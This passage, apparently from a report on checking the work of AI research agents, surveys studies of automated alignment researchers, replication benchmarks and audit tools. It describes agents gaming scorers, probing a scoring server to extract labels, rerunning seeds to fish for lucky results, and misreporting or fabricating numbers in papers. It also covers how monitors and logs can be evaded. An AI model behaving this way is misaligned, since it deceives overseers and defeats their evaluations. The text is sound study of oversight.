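For an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 0.5 points with 10,000 questions and 3.2 points with 200. The score would not show that the schedule helps larger models or works on other data, or that the gain came from the schedule rather than from some other change in the agent's code.

### Nine agents working toward one score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of how far agents can get when a held-out score is their only guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the study, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details. The agents had to find better methods for weak-to-strong generalization and were scored on the performance gap recovered (PGR).

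The supervisor model had half a billion weights and the student had four billion. They had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best PGR they reached was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and could reuse each other's code. The researchers removed all true labels from the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

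The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score.

To test whether the gains carried over, the researchers applied the two best methods to judging mathematics solutions and code, adjusting only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

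The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top performers, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The method corrects the supervisor's labels by combining them with the student's own leaning toward one reply or the other, and on the production data those leanings were too weak to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the leanings badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. The 0.97 was a real result for two small models and one kind of data, but it was a poor predictor of how well the agents' ideas would work on a production model.

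### Keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and had the strong model choose that answer. On the coding task, an agent that was supposed to predict whether code was correct instead ran it against tests and read off the results. Neither trick helps explain how a weak supervisor can train a strong model.

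Wen and colleagues included a second, held-out test set of harder or differently sourced questions, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data scored well on it too, so the held-out scores did not reveal the tricks. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries but does not describe how. Reading the methods would have been enough to catch them, since neither method used the weak supervisor. Anthropic recommends that people inspect agents' methods as well as their results, and Wen and colleagues add that future studies should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

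Some hacks went through the scoring server. The server never revealed a true label, but an agent could change one prediction, submit again and see whether the score rose or fell. If the test has N questions, one changed prediction moves the PGR by

1 / ( N × (ceiling − weak) ),

upward if the new answer is right and downward if it is wrong. With 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, that is 0.005, which is small but perfectly readable. The agents picked out the five questions they were least sure of and extracted the labels in this way. Others reran a method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Limits on submissions helped only when they were as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours, because under looser limits the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same hacks. None of the researchers had predicted any of these hacks.

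A scorer can't check an agent's work if the agent can edit it, and a scorer that the agent can query freely reveals a little of the answer each time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to deal with both problems in a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, such as deception and flattery. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks whose questions the agents never saw. The agents' goal was to maximise the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so an agent gained nothing by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring another. For example, improvements of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0.

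One more benchmark was hidden from the agents. Their instructions didn't mention it, and the operating system blocked access to its data. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the paper before any results came in. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 compared the paper with the code and looked for forbidden shortcuts, and the scorer accepted only methods that had passed this check. On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

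After the runs, a monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to disguise a banned plan. Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 methods. This is encouraging, but the monitor was the same model as the agents, and the count includes only the cheating it recognized. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection.

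Even a well-protected score can overstate how good a method is. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods, and the benchmarks averaged about 200 questions. If all 150 methods were 70% accurate and their errors were independent, the top scorer would appear about eight points more accurate than it was. Chen and colleagues accept that their figures are biased upward for this reason. They used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen one in conversations that another AI wrote for the test and that had played no part in any selection.

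A small test can also miss damage. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities. The model's ability to follow instructions still fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check used about 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only drops larger than 11 to 13 points.

### "Alien science" and claims without a cheap check

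For now, people can understand the methods these agents invent. Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking the methods than they would have needed to invent them. Some of the methods were already strange. One, which reached a PGR of 0.75, scored each training example by how well its weak label fitted the strong model's internal representation of similar examples, and then trained on the higher-scoring half.

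Wen and colleagues warn of "alien science", in which agents optimized only for outcomes produce ideas that work but that nobody can follow. The score would still be valid for the data it was computed on, but people could not predict where the idea might fail. They suggest training agents to be legible as well. The frozen papers in the follow-up study are a step in that direction, though readers of an accurate description of a method may still not understand why it works.

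Explanations of why a method works are hard to check even when the method is simple. Suppose the agent writes that its schedule works because smaller steps at the end of training let the model settle. The held-out score is 70.8% whether or not this is true. The engineer can test the explanation by running a schedule with the same ending and a new beginning, but each test requires another experiment, and the result may also fit a different explanation.

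Other findings are observations that nobody can repeat. If an agent monitoring a river reports that a pollutant's level tripled for ten minutes one night, the overseer has only the sensor's records, which somebody must interpret. Interpretation can be the weak point even in a laboratory. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, a robotic system that synthesized dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified the materials it made.

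Conceptual claims are harder still to check. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks, with clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, as when most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Whether PGR is a good measure of progress in oversight is a question of this sort, and it cannot be settled with a PGR score. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to design such measures themselves, and any flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that optimizes for it.

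### What outcome signals reward

Outcomes are still worth relying on wherever they are available. Scientists have repeatedly come to agree on truths that nobody knew before, partly because some ideas solve practical problems or predict experiments correctly and others do not. Developers can likewise use reinforcement learning to reward an agent when its proof compiles or its method scores well. This works for acquired knowledge, where a weak supervisor's guesses would be only noise, because nobody has to know the answer in advance.

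However, an outcome signal rewards finding something but not sharing it. A company that profits from a better training method has good reason to look for one and to keep it secret. An agent rewarded for its checkpoint's held-out score gets the same reward whether or not its paper mentions the schedules that failed. The engineer could also reward the paper according to how convincing she finds it, but then the agent is again learning to satisfy her judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that survive such training to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

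## Tracing reported results to the records of the experiment

Even an agent that has learned to write convincing papers usually saves its code, settings and results as it works, and the surrounding software may log its commands. The engineer can compare the paper with these records to see whether the agent did what it says it did. This is often the easiest way to check an empirical claim, because she doesn't have to run anything herself.

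### Finding the run behind a number

She starts by listing the paper's claims. For each one, she looks for the run that should support it, along with its code and settings, and checks whether these records agree with what the agent wrote. If she can't find the run, she leaves the claim undecided.

Checking a reported result means tracing it to the run that produced it, not just finding the number somewhere in the files. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, has its grader first decide which measurement would support the claim, to avoid settling for whichever number looks best. The grader then looks for the command that produced the number and for evidence that it really ran, such as a plausible running time, lines in a training log and output files of a sensible size. Timestamps help, since a file older than the run must come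 from somewhere else. The grader also does this for the baseline, because a new method can easily beat a baseline that the agent never ran or ran badly.

Suppose the engineer does this for the 70.8% and finds in the logs that the agent trained with its new schedule ten times, changing only the random starting weights, and measured accuracies of 69.7, 69.9, 70.0, 70.0, 70.1, 70.2, 70.3, 70.4, 70.6 and 70.8%. One run did score 70.8%, but the mean is 70.2%, so the average gain over the 70.0% baseline is 0.2 points, not 0.8. The agent reported its best run as if it were typical, much as some agents did in Owen's study.

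### How often papers and records disagree

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents received the original paper with its code and data and had no time limit. They knew the rules in advance, including that every number had to trace to a log entry. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked each of the 135 resulting papers four times against the agent's working files.

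No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity test. The judge found that 90 papers did not match their code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. All 21 papers that passed the integrity test came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15 papers), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). The test is strict, since a paper has roughly 18 integrity criteria and fails if it misses one. But strictness does not explain the results of the other six agents, because none of their papers met 90% of the criteria.

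An agent's own checks can miss experiments that never ran. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The program it wrote to confirm that every experiment had finished took its list from the launch script instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. To find out whether anything is missing, an overseer has to compare the records with a plan written beforehand. Here that would often have been impossible, because 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the required files, which could include a timestamped plan and a training log for each run.

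In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers and compared each paper with its files by hand. Results or settings did not match the files in 5% of papers by Codex (running GPT-5.4), 31% by Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and 77% by Kimi Code (K2.5). Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported baselines it had never run.

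Someone reading only the papers would have had little chance of noticing. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Other AI reviewers, which could also read the code and logs, gave all three agents' papers average scores 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. Because these were different reviewers, access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

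The rates vary with the agents, the tasks and what counts as a failure. Lee and colleagues also cite MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a much more encouraging result. In five cases a helper agent made up or misrepresented a result, but the agent in charge had instructions to double-check its helpers' work and caught all five before the final draft. The study covered only two papers, and the instructions probably mattered. When Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts, they found that agents checked their own work too leniently in 58.

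### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents mostly make numbers up by going back to the 135 papers and the judge's verdicts. Agents failed only 1% of the criteria on results typed directly into the code, compared with 52% of those on whether the code matched the paper and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced. In typical failures, an agent claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when it had run nine.

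Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Setting aside 45 that were not results, they traced 158 to the right source and found no support for the other 53. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. After adjusting for how they had sampled the numbers, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were of this kind. One agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method that belonged to the baseline. Other agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of several, which is the same error as the 70.8%.

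An automatic check that only tests whether a number appears in the files is nearly useless, because it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

The same weakness makes the four-in-five figure less informative. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered reported numbers slightly so that they were certainly wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. An invented number would usually have a match too, so the annotators would have put it in the "wrong source" group. In one case, the match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which is surely a coincidence. The specific examples are better evidence of misattribution than the overall share. The six numbers with no match don't prove fabrication either, since an agent may have calculated a number without saving it or quoted it from another paper.

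### Testing a match against decoys

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for the right source, using fixed rules and no AI model. For each number, it collects the words around it in the paper. It then searches the result files for values that round to the same number and collects the words that label them, such as column headings and file names. It ignores the agent's prose, notes and code, since repeating a number there is not evidence for it. If C is the set of words around the reported number and E the set of words that label a matching value, the match scores

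|C ∩ E| / ( √|C ∪ E| · √|C| ).

The numerator counts the words that the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score of long sets, which overlap with almost anything. In one paper, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12.

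A good score can also arise by chance in a file full of similar numbers with similar labels. The checker guards against this with ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, skipping 0.4583 itself. The checker scores each decoy in the same way and counts the number m that do at least as well as the reported value. It then calculates

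p = (1 + m) / 11

and certifies the number only if p is at most 0.1 and the score is above the threshold. A single successful decoy gives 2/11, or about 0.18, so the reported value has to beat all ten.

For the schedule's 70.8, the decoys are 69.8, 70.0, 70.2, 70.4, 70.6 and five values above 70.8. If the logs label all ten runs the same way, four decoys match a run as well as 70.8 does, so p is 5/11, or about 0.45, and the checker does not certify the number. This result shows that nothing in the files singles out 70.8, which gives the engineer a reason to look, but it doesn't show that the agent picked its best run.

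Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications they reviewed. However, the checker certified only about 23% of the results. On papers not used to develop it, the annotators could trace 57% of the numbers it had left uncertified. An overseer can accept most certified numbers as accurately reported, but she would be wrong more often than right if she treated uncertified numbers as false.

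Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the same evidence to Claude Opus 5.5. It recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Among the labelled numbers not used for tuning, the checker and the model agreed in accepting 52, of which 51 were traceable. It makes sense to let the checker certify what it can and to use the model to sort the rest for a person to review.

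The checker finished 99 of the 135 papers. On average, it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% of every other agent's. It certified 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's, although the judge had rated that agent's papers almost as highly as Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reported its headline results more carefully than the rest.

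### Two judges, two pass rates

The figure of 21 passes depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, using the same instructions and criteria but different software to run it. It passed 12 papers on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges gave the same verdict on 22 of the 30. Randomness explains little of the disagreement, because each judge mostly gave the same verdict when it graded a paper again.

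AI judges may also favour agents from their own company. OpenAI's agents had the fewest failures under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's judges, but the Anthropic judge was especially lenient toward Anthropic's agents. It failed them on 8.1% of criteria, compared with 16.7% for the OpenAI judge. With so few papers, this could be chance. Nobody resolved the disputed criteria by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. For now, these judges are more useful for comparing agents than for estimating what share of their papers is sound.

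### Checking the code as well as the numbers

A reported number may match the records of a run even if the run used the wrong code. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, an auditing system that reads an agent's code and then runs it. In the static stage, ReAgent lists the paper's claims, finds the corresponding code and checks whether it does what the agent described. In the dynamic stage, it reruns the experiments and compares the results with the reported ones. It is allowed to repair a broken file path but not to change the method.

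Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system, but dropped 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Ding and colleagues found a similar lack of evidence in their survey of research agents. Of 24 systems, 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

The reported results could be reproduced in 33 of the remaining 96 repositories, but in eight of those 33 the code did not match the paper. One agent had attributed a lower error to a technique, while its code used a different one. Rerunning the code would not have revealed any of the eight mismatches, but ReAgent's static stage caught seven.

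ReAgent's static and dynamic verdicts were both correct for 71% of repositories, compared with 35% for Codex running the same model. The dynamic stage was right 91% of the time. The static stage was right 78% of the time, only about 7 points more than if it had called every repository clean, because 68 of the 96 had no static problem. The published figures imply that it caught 23 of the 28 repositories with static problems and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. That is accurate enough to show a person where to look, but not to condemn a paper on the verdict alone.

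The auditor should also be able to leave a result undecided. An agent reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent obtained only 30.66 because it could run only part of the process. A file that should have held a trained model contained a web page. ReAgent therefore labelled the result "blocked" instead of "mismatched".

### Turning claims into tests

Much of this work is interpreting sentences, which two readers may do differently. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, try to settle each claim's meaning once. In their tool, ARATest, a researcher or agent writes a short declaration of which quantities the claim compares, in which cases, and how much rounding to allow. Ordinary code then determines from the recorded evidence whether the claim holds, is violated or is inconclusive.

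One research team wrote that its method trains 8.4 times faster than a baseline, but the team's own table gives training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66, which is too high to round to 8.4. The team confirmed the error when He and colleagues contacted them. Checks of other claims are inconclusive because the printed numbers are rounded too coarsely. For example, if a gain of 21.8 points comes from subtracting 57.3 from 79.1, the true gain could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9.

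He and colleagues planted 553 errors in the tables of two papers. ARATest detected all of them, while an AI judge with the same evidence detected 342 and one with a calculator detected 319. None of the three raised a false alarm on 19 correct cases. This is strong evidence that code is better than a language model at comparing numbers, but the test assumed that the declarations were right.

Writing the declarations is the harder part. Of 243 claims from 33 papers and projects, only 54 received a declaration that AI reviewers accepted as faithful and that ARATest could link fully to the evidence. ARATest reached a verdict on 40 of these, finding that 32 held and 8 did not. Four of the eight violations came from the AI-generated summaries that ARATest used as input, not from the original work.

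If the agent declared that its schedule beats the baseline by 0.8 points on average over ten runs, ARATest would calculate 0.2 and report a violation. If the agent declared only that its best run beats the baseline by that much, the claim would hold. The engineer therefore has to read the declaration, just as she has to read the formal statement of a theorem.

Copying results into a paper automatically can prevent some errors. In *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, a program inserts every measured value from an archived record of the run, instead of the researchers typing it. The record includes the code version, settings, input data and random seed. The paper fails to build if a measurement has no recorded run or if two runs give different values for it.

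### Bad experiments and incomplete records

None of these checks shows whether an experiment was worth running. A score inflated by overlap between test and training data would still trace correctly to its run. Codex had the fewest mismatches in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but they judged 41% of its papers underpowered, for instance because it had used a single small dataset or run a stochastic comparison only once. Codex openly described many of these papers as pilot studies.

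Another weakness is that the agent often writes the evidence itself. The checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues accepts values from any ordinary results file, so an agent that typed 70.8 into one under a suitable label could probably get that number certified. Faking a convincing training log with matching timestamps takes more effort, but a capable agent could do it.

Developers can make a log tamper-evident with a hash chain, in which each entry carries a short code calculated from its content and the previous entry's code. If someone later edits an entry, the codes no longer match, provided that an independent party holds a copy of the latest one. The chain protects only the events that reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such logs, explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

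*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, but a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. This difference matters most for claims about what an agent did not do. A single authentic record of a forbidden action shows that the agent broke a rule, but showing that it never did so takes independent records that would have captured any such action.

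The engineer faces the same problem if the agent deletes nine of its ten runs and submits a folder with only the run that scored 70.8%. Everything in the folder is genuine and agrees with the paper. But the company's computing cluster keeps its own list of jobs, which the agent cannot edit. If that list shows ten training jobs of the same length, she can ask what happened to the other nine.

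## Repeating the experiment independently

The engineer learned from the logs that the agent had trained with its new schedule ten times, and that the average gain over the 70.0% baseline was 0.2 points, not 0.8. To find out whether the schedule would beat the baseline again, somebody has to repeat the experiment, and what she learns depends on how much of the original experiment is kept the same.

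### Rerunning, rebuilding and changing the conditions

A rerun uses the agent's own code and data. If the engineer also keeps the random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the training examples, she should get nearly the same accuracy as the agent reported. A large difference suggests that the agent invented the number, left out a file or used another version of the code. With new seeds, a rerun also shows how much of the result was luck. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code. For example, if the agent's test set overlaps with its training data, the rerun's accuracy will also be too high.

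Reruns often turn up problems. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the files that economists publish with their articles. Across 4,452 of these packages from five journals, the workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%), though many of the discrepancies may be small. In machine learning, the code is often incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues sampled 100 papers from a leading conference and found that 87 released code. Their auditing agent could find the code behind every result it traced for only eight papers.

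Rebuilding means writing new code from the paper's description without looking at the original. This exposes bugs in the original code and results that depend on a step the paper leaves out. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a paper whose selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's weights. In the released model, 6.31% had been trained. Rerunning the original code could have confirmed the accuracy without revealing the discrepancy, whereas rebuilding the method at 0.77% would have tested the claim as written.

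A description of a method is never complete. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compares a paper to a lossy compression of the research behind it. Whoever rebuilds the method therefore has to guess the missing details, and if the rebuilt version scores lower, the cause may be a bad guess.

A test under new conditions reuses only the claim from the original experiment. The engineer might try the schedule on a larger model or on other data to see whether the finding holds beyond the conditions the agent tested. If the schedule failed on a larger model, the original measurement could still be correct, but the engineer would know not to use the schedule there. The method from Anthropic's automated researchers failed a test of this kind when it gained half a point in production training, which was within the noise. Outside computing, new conditions usually mean new data. *ReplicatorBench*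 (2026) gives agents 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences but not the data for the replication, because human replicators don't start with it either.

### How much luck can explain

Suppose that the many earlier runs of the baseline, each with its own random seed, have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which means that about two thirds of them fall within half a point of the average. (The agent's ten runs vary somewhat less, by 0.33 points, but ten runs give only a rough estimate.)

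Now suppose that the new schedule is useless, so its runs also scatter around 70.0%. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the best of n runs will on average beat the baseline by

σ · d(n),

where σ is the standard deviation and d(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For one run d is 0, for two it is 0.56, and for ten it is 1.54. The best of ten useless runs therefore gains 0.5 × 1.54, or about 0.77 points, on average. That is nearly the whole 0.8 that the agent reported. A single useless run would reach 0.8 only about 5% of the time, but at least one in ten would do so 43% of the time.

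The average of all ten runs is a fairer measure. Its standard error is 0.5/√10, or 0.16 points, so the observed gain of 0.2 points is about 1.3 standard errors above zero. A schedule with no effect would show a gain at least that large about one time in ten.

More runs can settle the matter, but the number depends heavily on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain g, while accepting a 5% chance that a useless schedule passes, the engineer needs about

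n = (2.49 · σ / g)²

runs, assuming she already knows the baseline's average precisely. For a gain of 0.8 points that is three runs. For a gain of 0.2 points it is 39. An exaggerated claim is thus cheap to refute, while the modest claim that the agent's records actually support would take much more computing to confirm.

### Agents that reran their experiments for luck

InnovationEval, Owen's study at Epoch AI, shows agents exploiting this kind of luck. Owen gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. Each had to beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

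On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Rerunning Sol's code would probably have reproduced much of the 35%, because the extra training time was built into it. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

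Both agents nevertheless reported improvements. After making little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. With enough runs, random variation can make a useless method look like an improvement. The researchers discovered the reruns when they reviewed the submissions and read the transcripts, which showed that both models had recognized that rerunning would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them.

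Owen considers it unclear how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour. Even without the transcripts, an overseer could have caught the inflation by retraining the winning method with new seeds, because the new runs would not have been selected for a lucky score.

The test also soon stopped measuring discovery, because newer models' training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for that name but never mentioned SDPO when describing its work. Owen attributes the model's score mostly to memory. Even the models that knew the method fell short of the original result, so knowing the method was not enough to carry it out well.

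### What one successful replication adds

A passing result is more likely to be luck when most of the ideas tested are bad. Suppose that 10% of the schedules an agent proposes work, that a test detects 80% of those (its power), and that 5% of the useless ones pass by chance (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 work and 80 of them pass. Of the 900 that don't work, 45 pass. So 64% of the schedules that pass (80 out of 125) work.

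If the agent tries each schedule ten times and reports the best run, nearly all of the working schedules pass, but so do about 361 (40%) of the useless ones. The chance that a reported success is real then falls to about 22%.

Next, an independent replicator tests the 125 schedules that passed the honest version, with the same power and false-positive rate. This time, 64 of the 80 schedules that work pass again, along with about two of the 45 that don't work. About 97% of the schedules that pass both tests therefore work.

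That large gain depends on the replicator's errors being independent of the original agent's. Suppose that half the time the replicator repeats whatever error misled the original agent, perhaps because it uses the same contaminated test set. Then about 24 of the 45 useless schedules pass again, and a schedule that passes both tests has only about a 73% chance of being useful.

The same calculation in odds shows why. Each success multiplies the odds that a finding is true by

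power / false-positive rate.

A successful replication multiplies the odds that a finding is true by the chance that a true finding passes again, divided by the chance that a false one does. For an independent replication, this multiplier is 0.8/0.05, or 16. If the replication shares an error with the original experiment, so that a false finding passes again 52.5% of the time, the multiplier falls to 0.8/0.525, or about 1.5.

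The 10% starting figure is an assumption, and the rate may be lower for an agent that tries hundreds of ideas. If only 1% of its schedules work, a first success is real 14% of the time, and an independent replication raises that to 72%. An overseer would then need two replications before relying on the result.

### Replicators that make the same mistakes

Another AI agent is the natural choice to repeat an AI agent's experiment, but it is unclear how independent the two can be. Goel and colleagues, whose measure of shared mistakes, κ, helped to explain weak-to-strong training, also found that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

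The measure can be connected to the calculation above. For two models that are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, the chance that one is wrong given that the other is wrong is

e + κ(1 − e),

where e is the error rate. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time and have a κ of 0 share a given mistake 10% of the time. With a κ of 0.5 they share it 55% of the time, about the level at which a replication raised confidence only from 64% to 73%.

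Goel and colleagues measured κ on multiple-choice questions, using models from 2025 or earlier, and did not study replication. Two models that miss the same chemistry question won't necessarily introduce the same bug into a training script. But replicating a paper requires many small judgements about what it means, and two agents that tend to read papers the same way could make the same wrong choice.

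A related problem is that a second agent may grade the first one's work too generously if the two models are similar. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to exam questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct, but only 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. The judges also favored similar models from outside their own family, so choosing a judge from a different company does not remove the bias.

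The engineer can still make a replication more independent by using another developer's model and withholding the original code. New test questions would keep any overlap in the original test set from carrying over. It also helps not to tell the replicator that the target is 70.8%, because an agent that knows the target can rerun the experiment until it gets that number.

Independent attempts sometimes disagree, which is useful. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, August 2026) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning. Participants could make a fresh attempt at a paper that others had already covered, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the 2,226 papers. Some supposed refutations proved wrong on review. However, people set up and ran these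 agents, which probably made the attempts more varied than attempts by copies of one agent would be.

### How well agents replicate published work

In early 2025, the best agent tested on PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, scored 21%. On a smaller matched set, it scored 27% and people scored 41%, according to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which found no later results for the benchmark. But recent models score near the maximum on CORE-Bench, which tests the easiest kind of replication, rerunning released code that the benchmark's designers already know to work.

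Success rates are lower when the papers are not selected for working code. *RECLAIM*, whose grader traced reported results to the commands that produced them, covers 100 papers from a 2025 conference. For each paper, its researchers chose the experiment that needed the fewest resources to establish the main claim and fixed in advance how close a result had to come. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when code, data and trained weights had been released, and 27% when it had to train the model itself. Without code, the best rate was 15%.

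The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these agents were not the strongest available. Budget did not hold back the agents they did test, since failed attempts used on average 29% of the computing time allowed. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent rebuilt a method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually made such a check before starting a compute-heavy run.

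The agents also judged their own success poorly. They claimed 128 reproductions, and the grader confirmed 73 in all. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model overall, claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. In nine attempts, the agent reported a number from the authors' files instead of measuring it.

Results in other sciences are similar. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best earned 59% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the results. The agents often built plausible models and ran the right simulations, but did badly at checking whether the output supported the claim. Training may help. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* describes Faraday, an agent trained for replication that uses GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. Human experts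 preferred its work to that of Claude and Codex, but they compared only attempts on which an AI judge had already rated Faraday ahead.

According to 机器之心's Chinese news report *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), the review company SAI used AI to rerun the experiments in the 168 papers chosen for talks at the 2026 machine-learning conference. The conference had received nearly 24,000 submissions. SAI completed 105 full replications and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. 程 counts 92 papers with at least five checkable claims and reports the same eight successes. Some failures came from missing files or broken software, and 程 rightly warns against treating a failure to reproduce as evidence of fraud.

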